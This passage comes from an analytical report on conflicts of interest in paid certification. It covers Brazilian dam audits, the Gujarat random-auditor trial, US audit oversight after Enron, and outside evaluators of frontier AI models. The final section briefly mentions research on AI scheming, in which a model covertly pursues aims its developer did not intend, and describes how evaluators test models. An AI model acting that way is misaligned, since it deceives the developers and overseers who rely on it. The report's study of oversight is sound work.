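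|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | – | – | 17 | 39 |
| September 2023 | 456 | 420 | 27 | 9 |
| September 2025 | 457 | 421 | 14 | 22 |
| March 2026 | 458 | 416 | 18 | 24 |

ANM's comparison of filing rounds begins in late 2020, so it has no baseline from before Brumadinho. In the rounds it covers, the share of dams declared stable has stayed between 89% and 93%.

The totals are a poor measure of auditors' honesty, because many of the dams counted were already known to be unsafe or had owners who did not file. In March 2026, the owners of more than half of the 42 dams without a positive declaration had filed nothing, and six of those dams belonged to a single company in the northern state of Amapá. Of the 18 dams whose declarations did not confirm stability, eight had failed in every round since March 2024, and only four had been declared stable six months earlier.

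One of the eight is Vale's Forquilha III. Makoto Namba wrote in his email that, according to the Vale coordinator, VogBR was going to certify this dam in 2018.

Another company, Emicon, had positive declarations for all four of its dams on ANM's list in March 2025, but filed none for them the previous September or the following one. Owners may prepare the March declaration themselves, while an outside firm must prepare the September one. The pattern raises a question about owners who certify their own dams, but ANM's list does not identify who prepared each declaration, and Emicon may simply have been unable to pay for an outside audit. ANM later found the stability of one of the four dams, B1-A, marginal and raised its emergency level because the available studies were inconclusive, Itabira Online reported.

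The closures of 2019 could reflect more honest auditors, stricter criteria or fear of prosecution. The most useful evidence is TÜV SÜD's decision in March 2019 to stop vouching for nine dams. The firm was revising its own assumptions about them, so a higher official minimum was not the whole explanation. Its engineers may have become more honest or more afraid, and after 270 deaths and a criminal investigation, either motive would have favored the same decision.

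According to Itabira Online, ANM and other authorities also inspected dams more intensively after the collapse, and several dams lost their declarations as a result. In the model, this raises p as well as L. Stricter criteria probably mattered more later, as ANM added minimums and testing requirements to its rules.

Owners continued to choose and pay their auditors, so fear of punishment, closer inspection and stricter criteria explain the change better than auditors becoming more independent. The figures don't show how many of the 416 positive declarations in March 2026 were correct. Finding out would require backchecks, in which a second party repeats the auditor's measurements, as in the Gujarat trial.

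### The global tailings standard

Brumadinho also led to an international standard. In August 2020 the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), an association of large mining companies called the International Council on Mining and Metals (ICMM), and a network of investors published the *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management*. Companies adopt it voluntarily, although ICMM's members committed themselves to it. Its requirements are addressed mainly to the company that operates the dam:

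- Engineer of record: the operator appoints a qualified engineering firm, represented by a named senior engineer, to confirm that the dam's design, construction and operation meet the required standards. The operator may appoint one of its own engineers instead, which Brazil's Resolution 220 does not allow.
- Independent review board: outside specialists review the design and management of the dams whose failure would do the most damage. They must declare in writing that they follow good practice in avoiding conflicts of interest. For other dams, a single senior reviewer is enough.
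- Accountable executive: a senior executive who answers to the chief executive takes responsibility for the safety of the dams. The review board reports to this person.
- Disclosure: the operator publishes information about each dam, including the main findings of safety reviews, and keeps it up to date.

The standard also requires independent safety reviews at least every five years for the most dangerous dams, and the same contractor cannot carry out two in a row. Designers must guard against sudden failures such as liquefaction, whatever the trigger. This rule would have weakened BHP's argument that few engineers could have foreseen the particular trigger at Fundão.

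However, Samarco's review board and Vale's expert panel did not prevent the collapses. The standard makes such advice harder to ignore by requiring that a named executive receive it. The operator still appoints and pays the engineer of record, the board and the safety reviewers.

ICMM's members had until August 2023 to bring their most dangerous dams into conformance, and they have measured their progress with protocols that ICMM wrote. In 2025 ICMM reported that two-thirds of its members' facilities fully conformed, according to CIM Magazine's *ICMM reports two-thirds of tailings facilities now in full conformance*. This figure warrants some caution because ICMM is an industry association reporting on its own members.

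The Global Tailings Management Institute is supposed to make the checks more independent. It launched in 2025 and will manage a system in which outside assessors audit and certify individual dams against the standard, according to UNEP. Australian Mining reported that the institute would first set up its procedures and a database of auditors, then invite mining companies to sign up. Participating companies would have to disclose their audit results. The system was still not operating in April 2026, according to Mining Weekly's *GISTM gaining traction* (2026).

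The institute has ties to the industry. According to MINING.com's *Global Tailings Management Institute introduces inaugural board of directors*, its chair, Mark Cutifani, used to run the mining company Anglo American, and its deputy chair, Vicente Mello, is an executive at AECOM, a consultancy that works on infrastructure and environmental projects. Their experience is useful, but the institute will have to set rules for companies like those they have worked for.

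The institute's first chief executive, Ed Toms, spoke of "helping to appoint qualified auditors" in Canadian Mining Journal's *Global tailings institute advances toward certification rollout with leadership changes*. That could mean approving a list from which mining companies choose, or assigning an auditor to each dam. A list would still let companies choose lenient auditors. Assigning auditors would remove that choice, especially if the institute also collected the fees and paid the auditors.

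## The Gujarat trial of independent auditor assignment

In 2009 and 2010, researchers and the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ran a field experiment at 473 factories to test what happens when someone other than the client chooses and pays the auditor. About half the factories kept hiring their own pollution auditors, and the rest had to use auditors whom the researchers assigned at random. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) compares the two groups. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements in the same year, so their reports can be compared in a way that isn't possible for Fundão or B1, where nobody can know what a differently paid auditor would have written.

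### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, oversees about 20,000 plants and had too few staff to inspect all the polluting ones. In 1995 farmers sued the state over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the Gujarat High Court responded by requiring outside audits, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, which supports evaluations of public programmes, also supported the trial.) Each highly polluting plant had to hire and pay an audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit in three seasons, measure the pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the Board.

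The safeguards looked strict. Each audit team needed four qualified members and a new certificate every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates, and plants that filed no audit could be closed.

Most plants in the trial were textile factories, where a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 rupees (about $800). Plants that hired their own auditors reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, and people in the industry said a report could cost as little as 10,000. At such prices, many auditors could not have taken all the required measurements.

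The Board distrusted the reports and barely reviewed them. Manufacturers then asked the court to scrap the scheme because the Board never used the results. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the Board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

### Four changes to the auditor's terms

The researchers kept the existing system at 240 plants and changed the auditors' terms at the other 233:

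- Random assignment: each plant had to use the auditor it was given and could not dismiss it for an unwelcome report.
- A fixed fee from a central pool: auditors received 45,000 rupees per plant from money raised for the study. This covered the average cost of the measurements and left a small profit.
- Backchecks: staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
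- Pay for accuracy, in the second year only: the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

In the model G > p × L, random assignment reduces G, the certifier's gain from a false statement, because a plant can no longer reward leniency with next year's contract. Paying auditors from a central pool also stops the plant from withholding the current fee. G remains above zero, however, because an auditor who invented the readings saved about 26,000 rupees in travel, sampling and laboratory costs, and a plant could still offer a bribe.

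Backchecks raise p, the chance of detection. If each visit has an independent 20% chance of a backcheck, an auditor who makes ten visits has an 89% chance of at least one backcheck. Pay for accuracy raises L, the loss on detection, by up to 17,500 rupees per audit. An auditor saves more, 26,000 rupees, by inventing the readings, so the bonus alone would not have made honesty profitable even if detection had been certain. Auditors probably also feared losing future assignments or their certificates, or had reasons other than money to be honest.

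The higher fee could also have raised L by giving auditors a more valuable job to lose. This effect was probably small, because the fee exceeded the usual price by about 21,000 rupees, which was less than the extra cost of doing the work properly.

### How backchecks reveal false reports

Backchecks measured the same pollutants as the audits, at the same places and with the same methods, and half took place within ten days of the audit. The colleges that did them were certified to audit a different class of plant, so they did not compete with the auditors they were checking. Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants that had hired their own auditors, without warning those auditors, which let the researchers compare reported and repeated readings under both systems.

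A single mismatch proves little, because a plant's emissions vary from day to day. The accuracy score therefore combined many readings. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

d = (auditor's reading − backcheck reading) / standard deviation of backcheck readings,

where the standard deviation measures how widely the readings usually vary. They averaged d across the water pollutants and across the air pollutants, then took the midpoint of the two averages.

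One of the water tests measures how much oxygen microbes use to break down the waste. The legal limit was 30 milligrams per litre, but at plants whose wastewater received no further treatment, backchecks found an average of 191, with a standard deviation of 203. An auditor who reported 29 at a plant where the backcheck found 191 would score d = −0.80. Honest errors can make d positive or negative, so they tend to cancel out over many readings, while repeated understatement makes the average negative.

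The comparison is imperfect because plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the backcheck would take place. A plant could run its filters for the audit and switch them off afterwards, and an honest auditor would then have reported less pollution than the backcheck found. This may explain part of the gap, but it does not explain why plants could buy audits for less than the cost of the measurements.

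The reliability of a backcheck also depends on who picks the sample. A US rule on lead pipes requires water utilities to check a random sample of the pipes they have listed as lead-free. Each utility draws its own sample, and *Don't look now* (2026) notes that nobody outside the utility can verify the draw. If a utility cannot access an address, it selects another, so it can avoid pipes it would rather not examine.

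The paper proposes that every utility first file a checksum, a short code calculated from its list that would reveal any later change. The agency would then publish a random number that neither side had chosen, and a fixed formula would use it to select the sample. Anyone could repeat the calculation. In Gujarat, this would let the Board show auditors and the public that it had not targeted or favored particular auditors.

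### What the auditors reported

The clearest evidence of false reporting concerns particulate matter, the fine dust and soot in chimney gases. The legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Where plants hired their own auditors, 93% of the audit readings were within the limit, and 73% were between 75% and 100% of it. Backchecks at these plants found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit.

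Unlike the auditors' readings, the backcheck readings did not bunch just below the limit. They would have if plants had aimed just below it to save money, or if officials had set it at a level most plants could barely meet. The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had. Writing down a figure just under the limit cost less than measuring and documenting a low one, so the audits gave clean plants no credit for polluting less.

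| Measure | Plant hires the auditor | Auditor assigned at random |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, in audits | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings at 75–100% of the limit, in backchecks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "within the limit" readings in audits over backchecks, all pollutants | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |
| The same excess, water pollutants | 27.3 points | 10.7 points |
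| The same excess, air pollutants | 31.1 points | −3.4 points |

Across all pollutants, the new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some false reporting evidently continued, especially for water pollutants, and particulate readings still clustered below the limit.

The same audit firms reported more violations when their terms changed, so the results were not simply due to assigned plants getting more honest auditors. In 2010, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, its readings at assigned plants were 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit. The within-firm estimate of how far auditors understated pollution is less certain, because it could be due to chance. Still, the comparison suggests that expelling a few bad firms would not have solved the problem.

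### What the plants did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the plants' emissions. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the overall reduction at 28% and applies that figure to "air and water pollutants", which overstates the result for air. All four of the trial's researchers belong to J-PAL, a research network.

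The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because the Board rarely imposed severe penalties on plants slightly over the limit, so they risked little if their auditors reported honestly. Closure warnings and orders to disconnect a plant's utilities made up less than 10% of the Board's responses when its own inspectors found pollution up to 1.5 times the limit, and more than 70% when they found pollution above ten times the limit. The estimated average reduction also depends on a few extreme readings, and capping the highest 1% roughly halves it.

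The researchers tentatively estimated that the scheme cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of $7,300. They also tested more frequent inspections by the Board and concluded, in a grant report reproduced by Grantome, that these were a costly way to reduce pollution, because inspectors had to visit and threaten many plants to get a few to clean up.

### Limits of the trial

The researchers introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and the backchecks together, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They thought some parts would not work on their own. For example, an auditor could collect a higher fee and still make up the readings if nobody checked them.

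The evidence on the separate effects of accuracy pay and backchecks is weaker. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at plants with assigned auditors rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, but no comparison group had the other changes without accuracy pay. After a backcheck at one of their clients, auditors also became more accurate at plants that had hired them, which suggests that fear of detection matters even when the client pays.

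The two-year trial may have been too short for auditors and backcheckers to learn to collude. Roughly 30% of the plants filed no audit in a given year, and random assignment did not change that, so independent auditors could not help at those plants.

Pollution is unusually easy to check because a second team can take another sample within days, and in Gujarat the law set the limits. Dam safety depends more on judgement. At B1, new field tests might have exposed the doubtful strength ratio in the 2016 audit, but no measurement could have shown whether TÜV SÜD was right to accept a lower minimum in 2018.

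The trial also relied on a regulator that could act on unfavorable audit reports. In the year before the trial began, the Board cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants. Honest reports would probably have had less effect where no authority had such powers or used them.

### What Gujarat adopted

The Board's leaders approved the reforms in 2012, but the audits existed because of a court order, so the High Court also had to agree, which it did in January 2015. Since then, software has randomly assigned auditors to plants throughout the state, and plants pay a fixed price. J-PAL notes that neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the match. The Board was still using random allotment for the 2020–21 audits, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

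The Board had also approved backchecks, but 3ie found in 2019 that the Board had not introduced them. Board officials read the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the Board had adopted the practicable suggestions and kept the rest for later. 3ie suggested that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, might explain the delay.

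The statewide scheme has no backchecks, so it removes much of G but does little to raise p. An official reading a report can spot a missing page, but can hardly tell whether an auditor measured a figure just below the limit or made it up. The 80% fall in false reports came from the full set of reforms, so the version that Gujarat adopted may not produce the same fall.

Odisha and Andhra Pradesh both studied the Gujarat model, but by 2019 neither had changed its system, according to 3ie. The Odisha State Pollution Control Board (2017) had published a plan to choose auditors at random, pay them itself, and charge the audited industries an annual fee of 15,000 or 25,000 rupees. Neither state had an existing body of outside auditors to build on.

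Random assignment became national policy in August 2025, when the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules for environmental audits throughout India. The rules bar auditors from judging their own earlier work and from having other contracts with the company they audit. A similar rule in Brazil would have prevented TÜV SÜD from certifying B1 while it held the "As Is" contract.

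The rules leave the size and payment of fees to later guidelines and do not require random backchecks. They also mention audits that companies commission themselves but do not specify how these fit with random assignment. In March 2026 the ministry chose the National Productivity Council, a government body, to run the scheme. The council's website later said that application forms for auditors would be "available soon".

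The researchers later tested a market in pollution permits in the Gujarat city of Surat, rather than repeating the auditor trial. The market relied on devices that sent live readings from factory chimneys. Plants in the market emitted 20 to 30% less than those under the usual rules, J-PAL reports. Such devices reduce the need for visiting auditors, but someone still has to make sure plants do not tamper with them.

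### Evidence from other markets

Duflo and colleagues summarise studies of credit rating agencies that also link payment to leniency. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies appeared to have more business at stake. A fixed difference between the agencies' methods would not explain this pattern. The finding agrees with the trial's evidence about G.

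Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams that assessed complex bundles of debt at a single rating agency. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the size of the difference between their assessments predicted later downgrades. As in Gujarat, people with similar expertise reached different conclusions when their incentives differed.

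A study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires is more relevant to Gujarat's missing backchecks. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) found that higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. This supports the researchers' view that better pay needs to be combined with monitoring.

In a companion study of the Gujarat market, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, even when plants hired them. This gives some support to the argument that reputation keeps client-paid certifiers honest, but reputation did not prevent widespread false reporting in Gujarat.

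## US financial auditors after Enron

Gujarat's reform took the choice of auditor away from the client, but publicly traded American companies still hire and pay their own financial auditors. In the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, the U.S. Congress instead restricted what else auditors may sell to the companies they audit, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. Some researchers now propose a similar board for AI.

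### Arthur Andersen's position at Enron

Enron, an energy trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits since 1997. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved the accounts each year. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work.

In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to an internal email about the meeting, they thought the fees could reach $100 million a year. That future income is part of G, the profit an auditor loses by refusing to sign. Enron supplied less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, far below the 15% at which ACCA's rules now require safeguards. But the partner who ran the audit from Houston had much more at stake, because Enron was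 that partner's main client.

Andersen's staff destroyed Enron documents as the SEC began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save a firm that had employed about 85,000 people. Andersen's loss, L, was therefore almost its entire business, which weakens the argument that reputation keeps client-paid auditors honest. The partners may have thought they were unlikely to be caught, put their own careers before the firm, or persuaded themselves that the accounts were acceptable.

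### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Much of the detail is in rules that the SEC adopted the following January and summarised in *Commission Adopts Rules Strengthening Auditor Independence* (2003).

- Hiring: a committee of the board of directors, made up of people independent of management, appoints, pays and oversees the auditor of a listed company. It must also approve the auditor's other services in advance, apart from a small exception.
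- Consulting: an auditor may not sell nine kinds of service to a company it audits. They include bookkeeping, valuations, legal services, running the company's internal audit and designing its financial information systems. Tax advice is still allowed if the committee approves it.
- Partners' pay: a senior partner on the audit may not earn a reward for selling the client anything except audit and related work.
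- Rotation: the lead partner and the partner who reviews the audit must leave after five years and stay away for five. Other senior partners leave after seven years and stay away for two.
- Cooling-off: a firm cannot audit a company if someone from its audit team took a job overseeing the company's financial reporting less than a year before the audit began.
- Disclosure: companies publish what they pay their auditor for the audit, audit-related work, tax services and everything else.

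An SEC rule that predates the Act makes auditor shopping more visible. A company that changes auditors must announce the change within four business days and describe any serious disagreement it had with the departing auditor in the previous two years. That auditor then writes a public letter stating whether it agrees with the company's account. Brazil's mining rules have no equivalent disclosure requirement.

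The consulting ban deals with the kind of pressure that Vale's "As Is" contract created at Brumadinho. The rotation rule is weaker because it changes the partners on an audit but not the firm. Congress ordered a study of firm rotation but did not require companies to change audit firms, so a firm can still hope to keep a client for decades.

Giving the decision to directors helps most when a bad audit would harm the client's owners. Directors are supposed to protect shareholders, who lose money when false profits come to light. The villagers below a mining company's dam, by contrast, have no representatives on its board.

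### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The PCAOB registers audit firms, sets auditing standards, inspects firms and punishes violations. Public companies and brokers fund most of its work through mandatory fees, so audit firms neither choose nor pay their inspectors. By law, only two of its five board members may be or have been certified accountants, and no member may receive money from an audit firm except a fixed pension.

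Firms that audit more than 100 public companies face an inspection every year, and smaller firms face one at least every three years. Inspectors choose most audits by risk and a few at random, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*. The most widely quoted result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means the auditor signed its opinion on the accounts, or on the client's financial controls, without enough evidence to support it.

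A deficient audit can still reach the right conclusion. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports*, from an association that represents audit firms, notes that only one of 312 audits the board reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. (The 312 are presumably the largest firms' audits, since the board reviewed 780 in all.) The point is fair, though it serves the industry's interests. But the low number of corrections does not prove that the other accounts were right, because an auditor who gathered too little evidence may have missed an error that nobody has found since.

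PCAOB inspectors mainly examine the auditor's files and question its staff. They do not recount the client's inventory the way a backcheck in Gujarat repeated a pollution reading. An inspection can therefore detect poor documentation more easily than a false statement that is well documented.

The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for 12 months. If the firm has not fixed the problems by then, the board publishes them, as it did in September 2026 for two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). The delay gives firms a reason to fix the problems, but clients may rely on a firm for a year without knowing about them.

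### KPMG and the leaked inspection lists

KPMG, one of the "Big Four" accounting firms along with Deloitte, EY and PwC, had been doing worse than its rivals in inspections. Between 2015 and 2017 it obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, through former PCAOB employees it had hired and a contact still working there. KPMG staff then re-reviewed those audits and, according to the SEC, altered some of the files after the firm had issued its opinions. The firm reported the scheme after an employee raised concerns in early 2017. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating by its staff on internal training exams.

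Gujarat's auditors had to take care over every reading because they could not predict which ones would be backchecked. A financial audit firm that knows which audits inspectors will review can tidy those files and neglect the others. The share of audits found deficient then falls, even though the audits that investors rely on are no better. Firms could learn which audits were on the list by hiring inspectors, because the Act's cooling-off period applies to auditors who join a client but not to inspectors who join an audit firm.

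Inspection also failed to stop a cruder fraud. In May 2024 the SEC shut down the public-company practice of BF Borgers, a small Colorado firm whose deficient audits and reviews had gone into more than 1,500 company filings. According to the SEC, the firm's staff copied the previous year's audit papers, changed the dates and recorded planning meetings that never happened. This resembles the invented readings in Gujarat, and it happened despite registration, inspections and severe penalties.

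### Studies of the reforms

Several countries, including China, long refused to admit PCAOB inspectors even though their audit firms had clients listed in the United States. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) uses this difference in access to compare auditors who could be inspected with auditors who could not. Those who could be inspected gave more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients' accounts showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. These are indirect measures of quality, and the countries differed in other ways. But clients paid the auditors in both groups, so the comparison suggests that a higher p improves audits even when G remains.

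Clients sometimes reward inspected auditors too. A company that needs outside money benefits from an audit that investors trust. In *Regulatory Oversight and Auditor Market Share* (2017), Aobdia and Shroff found that non-US firms gained 4% to 6% in market share after the PCAOB published inspection reports on them, at the expense of local competitors that the PCAOB did not inspect.

The evidence for the consulting ban is weaker. In *Auditor Independence, Non-Audit Services, and Restatements*, Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) studied the fees companies paid their auditors from 1995 to 2000, before the ban. They found no significant link between whether companies corrected their accounts and how much they paid for financial systems or internal audit work, two of the services that Congress barred. They did find a link for a miscellaneous group of other services, while companies that bought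 tax advice from their auditors corrected their accounts less often. But companies can only correct errors that someone has discovered, and a compromised auditor is less likely to discover them. The study therefore weakens the case for banning these services but doesn't show that they were harmless.

Partner rotation has had little measurable benefit. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used the PCAOB's own data, found that audit quality did not decline over a partner's five years and improved little under a new partner. This is plausible because the new partner belongs to the same firm and has the same interest in keeping the client.

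### The fall in deficiencies in 2025

Deficiency rates across all inspected firms fell from 38% to 23% in the 2025 inspections, according to PCAOB figures given in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

| Type of audit firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Big Four, US | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected less often | 53% | 32% |
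| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

The Big Four matter most because they audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value. Their deficiency rate was 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, then 26% in both 2022 and 2023. Their audits are unlikely to have become twice as bad in two years and then three times better in the next two. Changes in which audits the inspectors chose, or how strictly they judged them, probably explain part of the movement.

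George Kramer, a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that recent trends pointed to a Big Four deficiency rate of 14% to 17%, but the actual rate was 8%. EY had the steepest fall, from 18 deficient audits out of 64 to 3 out of 64. Kramer puts the odds of that happening by chance at about 1 in 6,000. Inspectors would also have found fewer deficiencies if they had picked easier audits, which his calculation does not rule out.

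Audit firms can contest a draft report before the PCAOB and then ask the SEC to review the final version, both in private. Kramer thinks some firms may have had findings removed this way, partly because the dates of the four reports span nine weeks, but he acknowledges that this is speculation. The PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work at EY, and Kramer wants to know whether they stayed out of decisions about the firm.

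Other figures fit his theory less well. US firms outside the global networks, which have far less political influence, improved by more percentage points than the Big Four. The acting chair had also reported better preliminary results for the largest firms before the new chair took office. But the networks' foreign members did not improve, and Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that an international survey of audit regulators found slightly more audits with problems in 2025. The PCAOB says it is still trying to identify the causes.

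### The board's position in late 2026

Congress made the PCAOB a nonprofit corporation, not a government agency, and only Congress can dissolve it. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have dissolved it, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has extensive control over the board, appointing its members and approving its budget and rules. The 2002 Act allowed the SEC to remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that restriction in 2010 and left the board in place.

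The SEC has used this control. It forced out the chair, Erica Williams, in July 2025 and has since replaced all but one of the board's members. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, took office in February 2026. The board's 2026 budget of $362.1 million was 9.4% smaller than the previous year's. The board has approved $350 million for 2027, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

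Enforcement changed most abruptly. In 2025, the board completed 28 disciplinary cases over audits before Williams left and five afterward, according to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*. More than 98% of the year's $17.6 million in penalties for such cases came under Williams. Staff hurrying to finish cases before the change of leadership may explain some of the difference.

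Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that PCAOB chair Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, which could let inspectors cover more audits. It would also give the firms some influence over which audits are inspected. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that in June 2026 the board proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. The amended quality-control standard takes effect on 15 December.

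The PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates* (2026) lists five new specialist enforcement units and warnings to 97 delinquent firms that they could lose their registration, both announced in November. Umesh writes that the board's new strategy directs enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. If the board applies that narrowly, an auditor who signs without evidence but happens to be right will face less risk of enforcement. TÜV SÜD's declarations for the B1 dam would have looked harmless by that test until the dam collapsed.

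### Repair or damage limitation

Supporters of the American system can argue that it has fixed the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own auditors. An auditor can no longer sell a company it audits the mix of services that Enron bought from its auditor, inspections appear to improve audits, and some clients prefer an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. Financial auditors also face risks that dam certifiers seldom do, because investors can sue them and false profits tend to come to light when a company runs out of cash.

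The evidence better supports the view that oversight limits the damage. The company still chooses the auditor and can replace it, so the auditor still gains from pleasing the company, though less than at Enron. KPMG cheated on its inspections even though it had much to lose. The best studies compare auditors with different chances of being inspected, all of them paid by their clients. These studies show that oversight helps, but they can't show how much better audits would be if someone else assigned and paid the auditors, as in the Gujarat experiment, which nobody has repeated with American companies.

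The system also depends on continued political support. Between July and December 2025 the number of penalties fell sharply, although Congress had not amended the Act, and auditors deciding whether to sign had to revise their estimates of p and L. Monitoring is also fragile in Gujarat, but a plant there cannot dismiss an auditor for an honest report, even if the regulator employs few inspectors.

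## Outside evaluators of frontier AI models

Frontier AI developers have mostly worked with outside evaluators without rules like those for American financial audits. A developer chooses which organisations may test an unreleased model, what they may see and for how long, and negotiates what they may publish. Some evaluators charge nothing, so they have no fee to lose, but they still need the developer's permission to test the model.

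Four organisations are especially prominent. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) is a nonprofit that studies the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. Apollo Research, founded in London, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developer did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test models for dangers such as helping users carry out cyberattacks.

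### From invitation to publication

The developer usually has to initiate an outside evaluation, because outsiders seldom know that a new model is ready. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, says its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to confirm a developer's results, add an independent method and supply missing expertise. The government institutes have also relied on voluntary agreements. In August 2024 CAISI's predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release.

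The evaluator and the developer then agree on confidentiality. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy for information about its access to unreleased models, its relationships with developers and its funding. Only selected METR staff have information at the most restricted level. This secrecy protects a developer's launch plans, but it also means the public may never hear of a test that produced no report.

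METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1, an Anthropic model, in September 2026. According to METR's summary (2026), the work was unpaid, and Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to the model, including the visible reasoning it writes before answering. METR ran a few tests, one of which measured how well the model could carry out open-ended research and report on it.

Those tests supplemented METR's main sources, which were its knowledge of earlier models and what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. VogBR similarly depended on its client when it took Fundão's factor of safety from Samarco's own analysis. METR disclosed its sources, so readers can take the dependence into account, but they cannot check the scores.

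METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final wording. The text appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities, tests and risks. METR's approval prevented Anthropic from attributing to METR a view it did not hold, but readers cannot see what changed between the draft and the published version.

METR also reviews the reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are safe enough, and this work is closer to an audit. In a 2025 pilot, METR received an unredacted risk report, an internal Anthropic team's critique of it, and written answers to questions, and it interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). In a March 2026 review, METR saw five passages that are not in the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026).

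### Who pays the evaluators

METR says on its "About" page that it is funded by donations. According to an August 2026 update, new commitments totaled about $71 million in six months. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given METR model access and tokens, the units in which developers charge for using a model. METR uses these for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so they are a benefit in kind even when an evaluation is unpaid.

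Apollo Research started with philanthropic grants, and its best-known work depends on access to unreleased models. British taxpayers fund AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce. Neither depends on developers' fees, but AISI has a financial link to the companies it tests. Anthropic backed the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI launched in 2025, and OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to it in February 2026. That money goes to outside researchers and does not fund AISI's tests, but AISI would still have reason to regret losing it.

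In September 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay Accenture, a consulting company, to place evaluators inside Anthropic. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in announcing the agreement, acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026). Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a commercial interest in public trust in the technology.

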